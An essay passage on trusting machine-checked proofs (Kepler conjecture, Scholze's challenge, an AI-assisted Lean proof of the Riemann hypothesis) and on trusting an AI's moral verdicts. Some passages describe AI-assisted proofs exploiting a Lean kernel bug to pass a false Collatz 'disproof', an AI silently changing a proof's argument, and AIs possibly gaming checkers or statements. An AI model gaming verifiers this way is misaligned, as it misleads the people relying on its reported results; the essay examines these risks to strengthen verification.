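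The critics are probably right, but the analogy can survive even if they are. Its first premise requires rational acceptance, and knowledge that is barely empirical is still knowledge. The retraction also doesn't affect the contrast between a checker whose method people understand and a genius whose method they don't.

Reductionists would object at an earlier point, because they deny that anyone has a default right to believe a speaker or a machine. This makes little practical difference for computer proofs, since mathematicians have plenty of evidence that the checker works, and that evidence can satisfy a reductionist. It could matter a great deal for an AI's moral claims, because if the acceptance principle covered them, people could believe them without evidence that the AI is reliable.

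### An AI's surprising moral verdict

Suppose an AI has answered 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions that people can settle, and got 990 right. (How anyone could establish such a record is a separate problem.) Now it reports, as in the earlier example, that insect farming is worse than any current war. What justification people have for believing this depends on whether the AI is a transparent process, a rational speaker or an opaque genius.

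Some moral computing is transparent. If a hospital has agreed on a rule for allocating kidneys, a program can apply it to thousands of patients, and its result for any one patient is as trustworthy as a long sum, provided the rule is right. The insect verdict does not come from a procedure that people know and have agreed on. A transparent checker would help less here than in mathematics. Duede and Davey require genuine axioms, and without agreed moral axioms, a checker that found no errors would show only that the AI's argument was valid. They ask only about scientific knowledge outside mathematics, and leave open how far such checkers could provide it.

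Burge's argument allows an AI to be a rational speaker. Graham notes that it covers any rational source, whether a human, a Martian or "an intelligent blob". The AI's verdict is intelligible even though the argument for it isn't, and a system that gets 990 hard questions right may well count as reasoning. But the entitlement to believe a speaker depends on speech being reliable in normal conditions, which Graham takes to be roughly those in which people's ability to understand language evolved and developed. Those were conversations with other humans. On Burge's view, a person can keep the entitlement outside those conditions as long as she has no reason to think she has left them. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person might therefore be entitled to believe it. But someone who knows she is dealing with an AI whose reasoning no expert can follow has a reason for doubt.

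The acceptance principle would help little here even if it applied to AIs. It permits belief only when there are no stronger reasons against, and the insect verdict conflicts with most of what people believe about insects and war. If the stranger had said that she grew up on the Moon, you would not have believed her. Even if people were still entitled to believe the AI, they would not know that the verdict is true unless the AI knew it, just as Rick's knowledge depends on Sally's.

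That leaves the opaque genius, which seems the best description of this AI. The warrant is then inductive, and we can estimate its strength. Suppose people would have given the verdict a 1% chance of being true before the AI reported it, and that the AI errs on 1% of questions, whether the right answer is yes or no. Of 10,000 claims as improbable as this one, 100 would be true, and the AI would endorse 99 of them. The other 9,900 would be false, and it would endorse 99 of those too. So the AI's endorsement raises the chance that the verdict is true from 1% to 50%. People would be foolish to ignore that increase, but it does not warrant outright belief.

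The same arithmetic gives a much better result for surprising theorems. Suppose each of the 10,000 claims came with a purported proof, only the proofs of the 100 true claims were correct, and a checker passed one faulty proof in a million. The checker would probably reject all 9,900 faulty proofs, so anyone could believe a claim whose proof passed, however unlikely the claim had seemed.

The 1% error rate is also probably too generous to the AI, because it comes from questions that people can settle, unlike the one about insects. If the AI errs on 20% of questions that people can't settle, it would endorse 80 of the 100 true claims and 1,980 of the 9,900 false ones, and the chance that the verdict is true would be only about 4%. Duede and Davey's network might similarly do worse on Appel and Haken's graphs than on the test graphs, but mathematicians could check a sample of Appel and Haken's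 graphs with an ordinary program. People can't check a sample of the AI's answers to moral questions that are beyond them. Past verdicts that people at first found absurd and later confirmed for themselves would be much better evidence than 990 answers that everyone already accepted, because they would show that the AI can be right when people are wrong.

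## Machine checking and mathematicians' doubts about their own proofs

Appel and Haken used a computer because their case analysis was too long for people to do. Other mathematicians have used proof assistants to check proofs that they had written and could follow but did not fully trust. What their experience means for the analogy depends on what these programs check.

### How a proof assistant works

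Someone using Lean begins by writing the theorem in Lean's exact language. Here is a very small theorem with its proof:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It means that for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p". The letter h names the assumption that "p and q" is true. Everything after `:=` is the proof. A proof of "p and q" consists of a proof of p, written h.1, and a proof of q, written h.2. Putting the two together in the opposite order gives a proof of "q and p".

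Lean turns this line into a proof object, a complete record of which rule applies to what. The kernel then goes through the record and determines that h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, so the pair proves "q and p". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If h.1 and h.2 were swapped, the kernel would find a proof of p where the statement requires a proof of q, and would reject the proof.

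Nobody writes out a long proof in this much detail. Users mostly write commands called tactics, which are small programs that search for the missing steps. They can also mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later.

HOL Light, an older proof assistant, checks each step as the proof runs. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes its kernel as a few hundred lines of code with ten rules of inference and three axioms. The rest of the program can produce a theorem only by having the kernel apply those rules. A faulty tactic may therefore fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false statement accepted as a theorem unless the kernel is faulty too.

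A small kernel lets people trust a proof without trusting its author. The kernel will reject a bad step whether the author is careless, dishonest, or an AI that nobody understands. Experts can closely study its few hundred lines of code, and they need to do so only once for all the proofs it will ever check.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that nobody has added an extra axiom. Mark Adams, who audited the largest HOL Light proof, thought an auditor "must assume malicious intent", because a dishonest user might look for a flaw in the system that an honest one would never run into. The same caution makes sense for an AI that developers have trained to get proofs accepted.

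### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The balls in that arrangement fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Mathematicians had reason to be careful with it. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the Berkeley professor Wu-Yi Hsiang had claimed a proof around 1990, and that he published counterexamples to Hsiang's proof.

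Hales and Ferguson followed a strategy that László Fejes Tóth had proposed in the 1950s, which was to study one ball and its near neighbours instead of the infinite arrangement. The obvious division of space into cells, which assigns every point to the nearest ball, does not allow the 74% limit to be proved one cell at a time, because a ball can fill more than 74% of its own cell. *Dense sphere packings* (2015), a review in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, gives the example of a cell shaped like a regular dodecahedron, where the ball fills about 75.5% of the space. Such cells cannot fill all of space, so a gain around one ball means a loss nearby. Hales and Ferguson had to invent a much more complicated division of space that accounts for these losses.

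They then represented the balls around a central ball as a graph, with a point for each ball and lines between close neighbours. The rest of the proof relied on three large computations:

- One program listed every graph that a counterexample could have. There were about 5,000 on the list.
- Another turned the geometry of each graph into systems of linear inequalities, about 100,000 in all, and showed that they had no solution.
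- A third proved about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most with up to six variables, that the other parts of the proof needed.

The nonlinear inequalities were the hardest, because a computer cannot try every value of a variable. It can use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges. Suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. On that range arctan x is never more than 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which doesn't prove that it is positive. But if we split the range at 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.983 on the lower half, so the difference is at least 0.017. On the upper half it is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39. Both bounds are positive, so the difference is positive for every x between 1 and 2.

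The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals, appointed 12 referees to check Hales's 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of code and data. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) quotes Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, as saying of the outcome, "We failed." After four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, said he was 99% certain that the proof was correct, but the referees could not certify it. Everything they had checked was as Hales said, but there was too much to check. MacPherson repeated Ian Stewart's remark that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is like *War and Peace* and Hales's proof is like a telephone directory. A reader may notice a mistake in a novel's plot because it doesn't fit the rest of the story, but the other numbers in a directory don't help a reader spot a wrong one.

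The code was also hard to read. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, count more than 50,000 lines in Hales's programs and 137,000 in Ferguson's, compared with fewer than 3,000 in the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem. Hales and Ferguson used tricks, often without explaining them, to make the programs fast enough for the computers of the time.

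The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006. In their foreword to the full version, the editors reported the reviewers' "strong degree of conviction" that the approach was essentially correct, but warned that people could not easily check every step reliably. *Science* reported that the *Annals* version also carried a disclaimer, though Hales mentions only a general policy that the *Annals* editors issued at the time. Under that policy, which is still on the journal's *Editorial Board* page, referees check the human part of a proof in the usual way, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line".

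Being 99% sure that a theorem is true is enough for most purposes, but mathematicians want more certainty because they build theorems on other theorems. If a result depended on 100 theorems, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 37%.

### Flyspeck

In January 2003 Hales, frustrated by the delay, announced a project to produce a formal proof and so bypass the referees. He called it Flyspeck, after the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". It took about 20 person-years of work, mainly by groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and came to about half a million lines of code. The project's completion notice, *AnnouncingCompletion*, is dated 10 August 2014. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the official account in 2017. The journal's editor, Henry Cohn, explained in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017)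 that the original referees had lacked "the time or energy to verify everything comprehensively".

The team kept the final statement simple so that people could judge it. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, whenever r is at least 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives the density, which is at most π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r approaches zero and the bound approaches π/√18, Kepler's figure of about 74%. A mathematics student can confirm, without reading any of the proof, that this is what Kepler meant.

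An ordinary computer could check the main argument in about five hours. The nonlinear inequalities, which the team split into more than 23,000 pieces, took about 5,000 processor-hours because HOL Light had to prove every arithmetic result from its basic rules. A second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands gave identical results.

The team used outside software that it did not need to trust. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with a system of inequalities like those that a counterexample would have to satisfy: x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels y and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5, and the system has no solution. In a large system, finding the right multipliers is hard but doing the addition is easy. The team let ordinary software find the multipliers and had HOL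 Light do the addition, for 43,078 systems. If the multipliers had been wrong, the addition would not have produced a contradiction and the check would have failed.

The project found hundreds of small errors and one serious gap. The gap was in a step of the 1998 proof that slides a group of balls around the central ball until they come close to another group. Hales and Ferguson had not ruled out that some other ball might block the movement first. Hales and his collaborators published a repair of about 13 pages in their 2009 revision. The referees' remaining 1% of doubt was reasonable because the proof was incomplete, even though the theorem was true.

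People, not the kernel, found this gap while writing out the argument in enough detail to formalise it. They also replaced much of the original proof, partly with a simpler division of space that Christian Marchal proposed in 2007, so they do not claim to have shown that the 1998 version is free of errors.

The Flyspeck team checked the list of graphs in Isabelle and nearly everything else in HOL Light. In HOL Light, they proved that if the list of graphs is complete and the nonlinear inequalities hold, then the Kepler conjecture is true. They proved the inequalities in separate HOL Light runs, but they translated the statement about graphs from Isabelle by hand. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". A mistake there would be a failure of statement match, which no kernel can detect.

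### Voevodsky's errors

Hales turned to formal proof because other people could not finish checking his work. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, also turned to it, because others had missed mistakes in his work. In 1999–2000 he lectured on a paper he had written in 1992–93, while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. During these lectures, Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was wrong. Several groups had been studying and using the paper since 1993 without noticing the error. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications and published the correction in 2006.

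The other error was worse. Carlos Simpson showed that the main theorem of another of Voevodsky's papers was false, and Voevodsky confirmed this a quarter of a century after making the mistake, according to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*. Two errors in about 60 papers is not a bad record, but it troubled him that they had lasted so long. He concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

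In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky said that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and that the most original ideas need the most verification. He wanted computers to take over much of the verification. Around 2010 he began to promote univalent foundations, a new basis for mathematics that he designed partly to make formal proofs easier to write. In an interview quoted in *Vladimir Voevodsky, June 4, 1966* (2017), he said he had "almost no doubt" that it would soon replace set theory, the usual basis. That has not happened, and Lean uses different foundations, but formal proof has spread without univalent foundations.

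### Scholze's challenge

Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, one of the most respected mathematicians alive, is developing condensed mathematics with Dustin Clausen. It is meant to replace topological spaces, the standard setting for ideas such as continuity. The plan depends on a theorem implying that an important branch of analysis still works in the new setting. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* describes how Scholze worked out the proof in one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. He had a hangover on the Friday but finished the proof that day because he was afraid he could not rebuild it after the weekend.

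On 5 December 2020 he publicly challenged users of proof assistants to formalise it. Scholze, in *Liquid tensor experiment*, thought it might be his most important theorem so far, and wrote that "being 99.9% sure is not enough". He gave several reasons for doubt:

- He believed that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups on condensed mathematics around the world had, as far as he knew, all stopped before this proof.
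- Other mathematicians would use the theorem without looking inside it, so a mistake could go unnoticed.
- The argument required him to choose a whole series of constants in exactly the right order.
- He had sometimes been very persuasive when he was wrong. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad he had twice received full marks for a wrong solution, and some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal mistake came to light.

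Johan Commelin, a mathematician at Freiburg, led the work in Lean. He worried that he might spend two years on it only to hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. Other people might be more confident in the proof than Scholze was. About a dozen mathematicians worked on parts that suited them, while Scholze answered questions online. At the end of May 2021, Lean accepted the part he had been most unsure about. The Lean community still had to remove a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, from the main theorem, and finished in July 2022.

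The proof turned out to be correct. Scholze told Quanta Magazine that the experiment had "changed drastically" his impression of what proof assistants could do. The proof takes a detour from the real numbers through a different number system, and his challenge had asked whether this was necessary. In a 2021 progress report, he wrote that the formalisation had also made clear to him why the argument worked, which he had not understood before.

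### What the check added

Scholze and Hales could each follow their own proofs, but a mathematician can follow her own proof and still have made a slip in it. If she has an independent 99.99% chance of being right about each of 5,000 steps, her chance of being right about all of them is about 61%. Thinking harder about the overall idea may not help, because a small slip can leave the idea looking just as good. A proof assistant's kernel checks the last step exactly as it checked the first. *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2023) is a talk subtitled "A case study in epistemology of proof".

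These cases support the analogy in one respect. Scholze had followed the proof and still wanted a machine to check it, which suggests that a machine's check can be more than a poor substitute for following a proof. The cases support premise 2 less directly, because both men already had good reasons to believe their theorems. A sceptic could agree that checking improves on human understanding and still deny that it can replace it.

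### What an ethicist could ask a machine to check

An ethicist can have doubts like Scholze's. Suppose her book-length argument has convinced her colleagues, but she remembers convincing them before when she was wrong. If she translated the argument into a formal language, a proof assistant could check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Any unstated premise she had relied on would show up as a gap.

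The ethicist could also look for contradictions among her principles. Suppose she believes that people ought to keep all their promises, that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. Now Ann promises to meet one friend in Paris and another in Rome, both at noon. By the first principle, Ann ought to meet each friend, so by the second, she ought to meet both. But she can't meet both, so by the third, it is not true that she ought to. A proof assistant could confirm the contradiction in a few steps, but it could not determine which principle the ethicist should give up.

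The proof checker also couldn't establish whether the ethicist had translated "ought" correctly. Perhaps she meant that a promise always gives Ann some reason to keep it, whereas the third principle is about what Ann should do once she has weighed all her reasons. In that case the formal version needs two symbols for "ought", and the contradiction disappears. The step most open to error in Flyspeck was translating a precise statement into another precise language, but an ethicist has to start from ordinary moral words, and people often disagree partly about what those words mean.

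The premises are a bigger problem because the ethicist, unlike Scholze, has no agreed axioms to start from. Suppose her argument has 20 independent premises and she is 95% confident of each. Even if a machine confirms that every step is valid, there is only about a 36% chance that all the premises are true. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the argument by itself does not give her enough reason to believe it. She is left with a conditional, like the one in Flyspeck's main theorem. Hales's team could prove the "if" part with further computations, but she has no computation that would prove hers.

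A check of this kind would still be useful for the AI's argument about insect farming, because philosophers could stop worrying about its several million steps and concentrate on its premises. If the premises fitted on a page and used familiar concepts, people could discuss them like any other moral claims. But if the premises also used concepts that no human language has words for, people would not know what they had to believe to accept the conclusion.

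## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof accepted before anyone understood it

Hales and Scholze could follow the proofs they wanted a machine to check, but when Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, no one, including him, could explain it from beginning to end. It therefore tests the analogy better than the proof of the four-colour theorem, whose overall plan mathematicians always understood.

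### What the hypothesis means

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the given number, and for a million it is at most about 550.

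The hypothesis is about the zeta function. The function's input is a complex number s, which has a real and an imaginary part and so corresponds to a point on a plane. When the real part is greater than 1, the function's value is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Elsewhere the sum has no finite value, but there is exactly one way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, except the point 1, while keeping it smooth in the strict sense used in complex analysis.

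The zeros of the function are the points where its value is 0. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½, which puts them on a single vertical line. Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the ripple grows like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. A zero with real part 0.8 would make the count stray much further than √x. Zeros to the left of the line have mirror images to the right, so a zero on either side would make the count stray further than √x.

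Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge's release of 20 November consisted of a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with no paper. The files contain 17 million lines of code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no comments. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments, and Alpöge admits in it that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

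According to Maier's summary of the note, the argument derives from a method Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. The method uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

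Alpöge also had a prose version, drafted with Claude, which he chose not to publish. He first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages. A later correction reduced this to about 60,000, which would still take eight years to read at 20 pages a day. So mathematicians had to judge the proof from the Lean code alone, whereas the people who formalised Scholze's theorem could ask Scholze about it.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

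Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had explained how to judge AI-generated Lean code on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposed four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The first question is whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and a person has to answer it. Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

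Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Sutherland (2026) reproduces the one-line definition in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In words, for any complex number s, if zeta of s is 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. The clause `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, where ℕ is the set of natural numbers, excludes the trivial zeros.

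Suppose someone had typed ℂ, the symbol for the complex numbers, in place of that ℕ. Every s is −2(n + 1) for some complex n, namely n = −s/2 − 1, so the clause would exclude every point on the plane. The statement would then be true because it would not apply to any zeros. Lean would accept a very short proof, as would every other checker. Only a reader who knew what the clause was for would notice that the theorem had become worthless.

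Leaving the clause out would have done less harm. The statement would then be false, because −2 is a zero whose real part is not ½, so no proof of it could pass. Checking therefore gives some protection against formal statements that are too strong, but none against ones that are too weak.

The difference matters for longer statements. Shortly before Buzzard wrote, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is good evidence that the statement is not too strong, but someone still has to read the definitions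 to make sure it is not too weak.

The experts who vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis had to read only one line and the library definition of the zeta function.

There is also some indirect evidence. Mathematicians already knew that the hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of the divisors of every number above 5,040. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality formally. A worthless version of the hypothesis would not have implied such a specific result.

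The archive also proves four other theorems, including a generalised hypothesis about functions that govern, for instance, how many primes end in 7. Three of these statements were new, so readers could not rely on earlier vetting. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses one at a time. One clause restricts a statement to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Without "strictly", the statement would be false, because some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part 0.

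### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

Compiling Lean code includes running the kernel on every proof, and it can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores.

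Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's files without errors on the day of the release. Rubinstein did the same on servers at the University of Waterloo. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the archive, and all of them obtained identical copies of the exported proof, a single file of about 62 gigabytes that contains every step in raw form.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both had Lean list the axioms behind the five theorems. The list contained only the three standard axioms used in ordinary Lean mathematics. If the proof had depended on a "sorry" placeholder anywhere in the 17 million lines, the list would have included it as an extra axiom.

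Code can compile and still prove something other than what it appears to prove. An AI might have redefined a familiar symbol so that the last line looked right but meant something easier to prove. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a separate file that states the theorem and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs found that this statement was the same as the one the archive proves. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

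### Whether the kernel could be wrong

Buzzard's fourth question was topical, because a serious bug had turned up in Lean's kernel that summer. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and that the proof had a faulty expression hidden in that part. The developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of it.

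The false disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, though only in a week-old version. Nanoda did check the place the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug of its own. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. An AI-assisted proof of a falsehood had got past two checkers, which is the best evidence against complacency about premise 1.

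In response, Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a falsehood. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that this guarantee assumes set theory is consistent and does not cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, so that the same bug would be unlikely to affect both versions. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

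The same company's AI had now found the Riemann proof and written one of its checkers, con-leche. But the checking did not depend on that AI alone, because people had written Lean's official kernel and nanoda without Claude, and the official kernel had checked the proof that con-leche is reliable.

For the Riemann proof, Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the five theorems depend on. Sutherland found that the versions of con-leche and its translation that came with Lean could not process one type of definition in the proof and gave no verdict. A newer version of con-leche accepted everything in just over three minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its time limit on five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised it.

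When the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence on 21 November, they listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. Maier reports that the kernel was still working through the exported file on the morning of 22 November, although it had already accepted each of the archive's files separately. The communities may have listed it slightly too early, but other checkers had finished by then and none had rejected anything. Sutherland told Scientific American, in remarks Maier quotes, that the chance of a hidden problem was practically nil.

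### A correct formal proof beside a different written one

Many formal proofs come with a written proof, which can be wrong even when the formal proof passes its check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted this version, which proves the theorem but does not fix the error in the written proof.

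An AI translator keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument contains a mistake, a faithful translation will never pass, so the AI has to find a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues then looked at a much harder case. OpenAI had announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. The company published a paper and Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. In one step, the paper controls a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the Lean code uses m + 5 and so proves something weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds for the effect of pressure and use different arguments to reach them. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but that only ordinary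 refereeing can establish that the paper's argument is correct. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

Buzzard found a more basic mismatch in OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in a mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (determining whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. But this result is about all possible texts, and it does not prevent experts from agreeing on what a one-line statement means.

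*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that the Riemann proof had no written version that could differ from the one checked, so it avoided the problem. An AI's moral argument would be more likely to come with a written version. Suppose an AI summarized its several-million-step argument about insect farming in three pages. Even if a checker confirmed that every step of the argument was valid, the summary might give quite different reasons for the conclusion, so people convinced by the summary could not assume that the check had vindicated it.

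### The shorter proof and the first readable accounts

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted *grh-lean*, a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, including Lean's official one, and all six had accepted it by the next day. Since the theorems are identical, this also removed any remaining worry about the official kernel's unfinished check of the original proof.

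The compact edition is less than half a per cent of the length of the original, and not much longer than Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem. At 40 lines to a page it would fill about 1,900 pages, which a determined specialist could read. The proof may therefore be surveyable after all, though someone could confirm every line and still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

People have also begun to explain the argument. An illustrated guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides it into three parts:

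- The first part shows that certain running totals over the primes stay below roughly √x throughout some very long ranges. One such range might go from 10,000 to a million, and there are others as far out as you like.
- The second part shows that a zero to the right of the line would push the totals above that limit somewhere in those ranges, so there are no such zeros.
- The third part uses the mirror symmetry of the zeros to rule out any to the left of the line.

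Mathematicians understand the second and third parts fairly well. All the difficulty is in the first, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory. Rubinstein's draft guide reduces that part to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. He wrote the guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, so the lesson of the Navier–Stokes paper applies to it too. The Lean check guarantees that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that a readable explanation of the proof is correct.

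### What machines and people each contributed

Machines checked every step of the proof, listed its axioms and compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement. People had to decide whether the statement meant the Riemann hypothesis, whether the axioms were acceptable and whether the checkers applied the right rules. They had done most of this before November. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit Alpöge's proof.

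Most mathematicians also took the word of colleagues who had run the checks. Anyone with doubts can still repeat the checks using Sutherland's files. The fastest one needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on a large machine.

So premise 1 holds even for a proof whose central part nobody could explain. The case is also good evidence for premise 2, but much weaker evidence for premise 3, partly because of statement match. To check a proof that insect farming is morally worse than any current war, someone would first have to define "morally worse" in a formal language. Suppose the definition compares total suffering and gives an insect's pain the same weight as a person's. The conclusion might then follow in a few lines from the number of insects on farms, much as the Riemann hypothesis would become trivial with ℂ in place of ℕ. Number theorists would agree at once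 that the ℂ was a mistake, but philosophers would disagree about how much weight to give insects, and about whether that weight belongs in a definition or is a moral claim that needs its own argument.

People could agree on a definition before the AI started work, as they did with Mathlib, so that the AI couldn't choose one to suit its conclusion. They could also test the definition on familiar cases, such as by checking that it makes torture worse than petty theft. But many definitions would pass every such test and still differ on insects. The zeta function does not have this problem, because its values where the original sum converges determine its values everywhere else.

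## Whether mathematical knowledge requires human understanding

Many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with the recent AI proofs, as De Toffoli and Duede report, partly because nobody can explain them. They feel that mathematics needs human understanding, which could mean any of these:

1. Nobody knows that a theorem is true until someone understands its proof.
2. A proof that nobody understands is not a proof.
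3. Understanding is what mathematics is for.

According to premise 2 of the analogy, whether it is rational to accept a theorem does not depend on whether anyone follows its proof. This is false if knowledge requires understanding and people should accept only what they know. It is also false if a proof must be intelligible and people should accept only theorems that someone has proved. But it could be true even if understanding is the whole point of mathematics. A proof that no one follows would not serve that purpose, but it could still give people good reason to accept the theorem.

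Understanding a proof takes more than following it. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that you understand a result when you have made it "fit in your brain" and could work it out again from its main idea. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without calculating that this is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. A calculator gives the right answer, 17,947, but doesn't show why it had to be odd. Similarly, a student can check every line of a proof without seeing why it works. She surely still knows the theorem, so anyone who thinks knowledge requires understanding should probably require only that somebody has followed the proof.

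### Thurston and Rav on what proofs are for

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. To show that results without understanding are not enough, he gave the example of a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that she didn't want the list. He also listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as a slope, a speed, and what a curve looks like under a very powerful microscope. Someone who knows only the formal definition has a correct account of the derivative but lacks most of what mathematicians know about it.

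Thurston's own career gave him a better argument. As a young man he quickly proved dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it. Thurston attributed this to how he had communicated his work, not to a lack of interesting problems. Few outsiders could learn from his papers, and he had assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves. In his next field, he sent about 1,200 people notes explaining how he thought, and many of them ran seminars on the notes.

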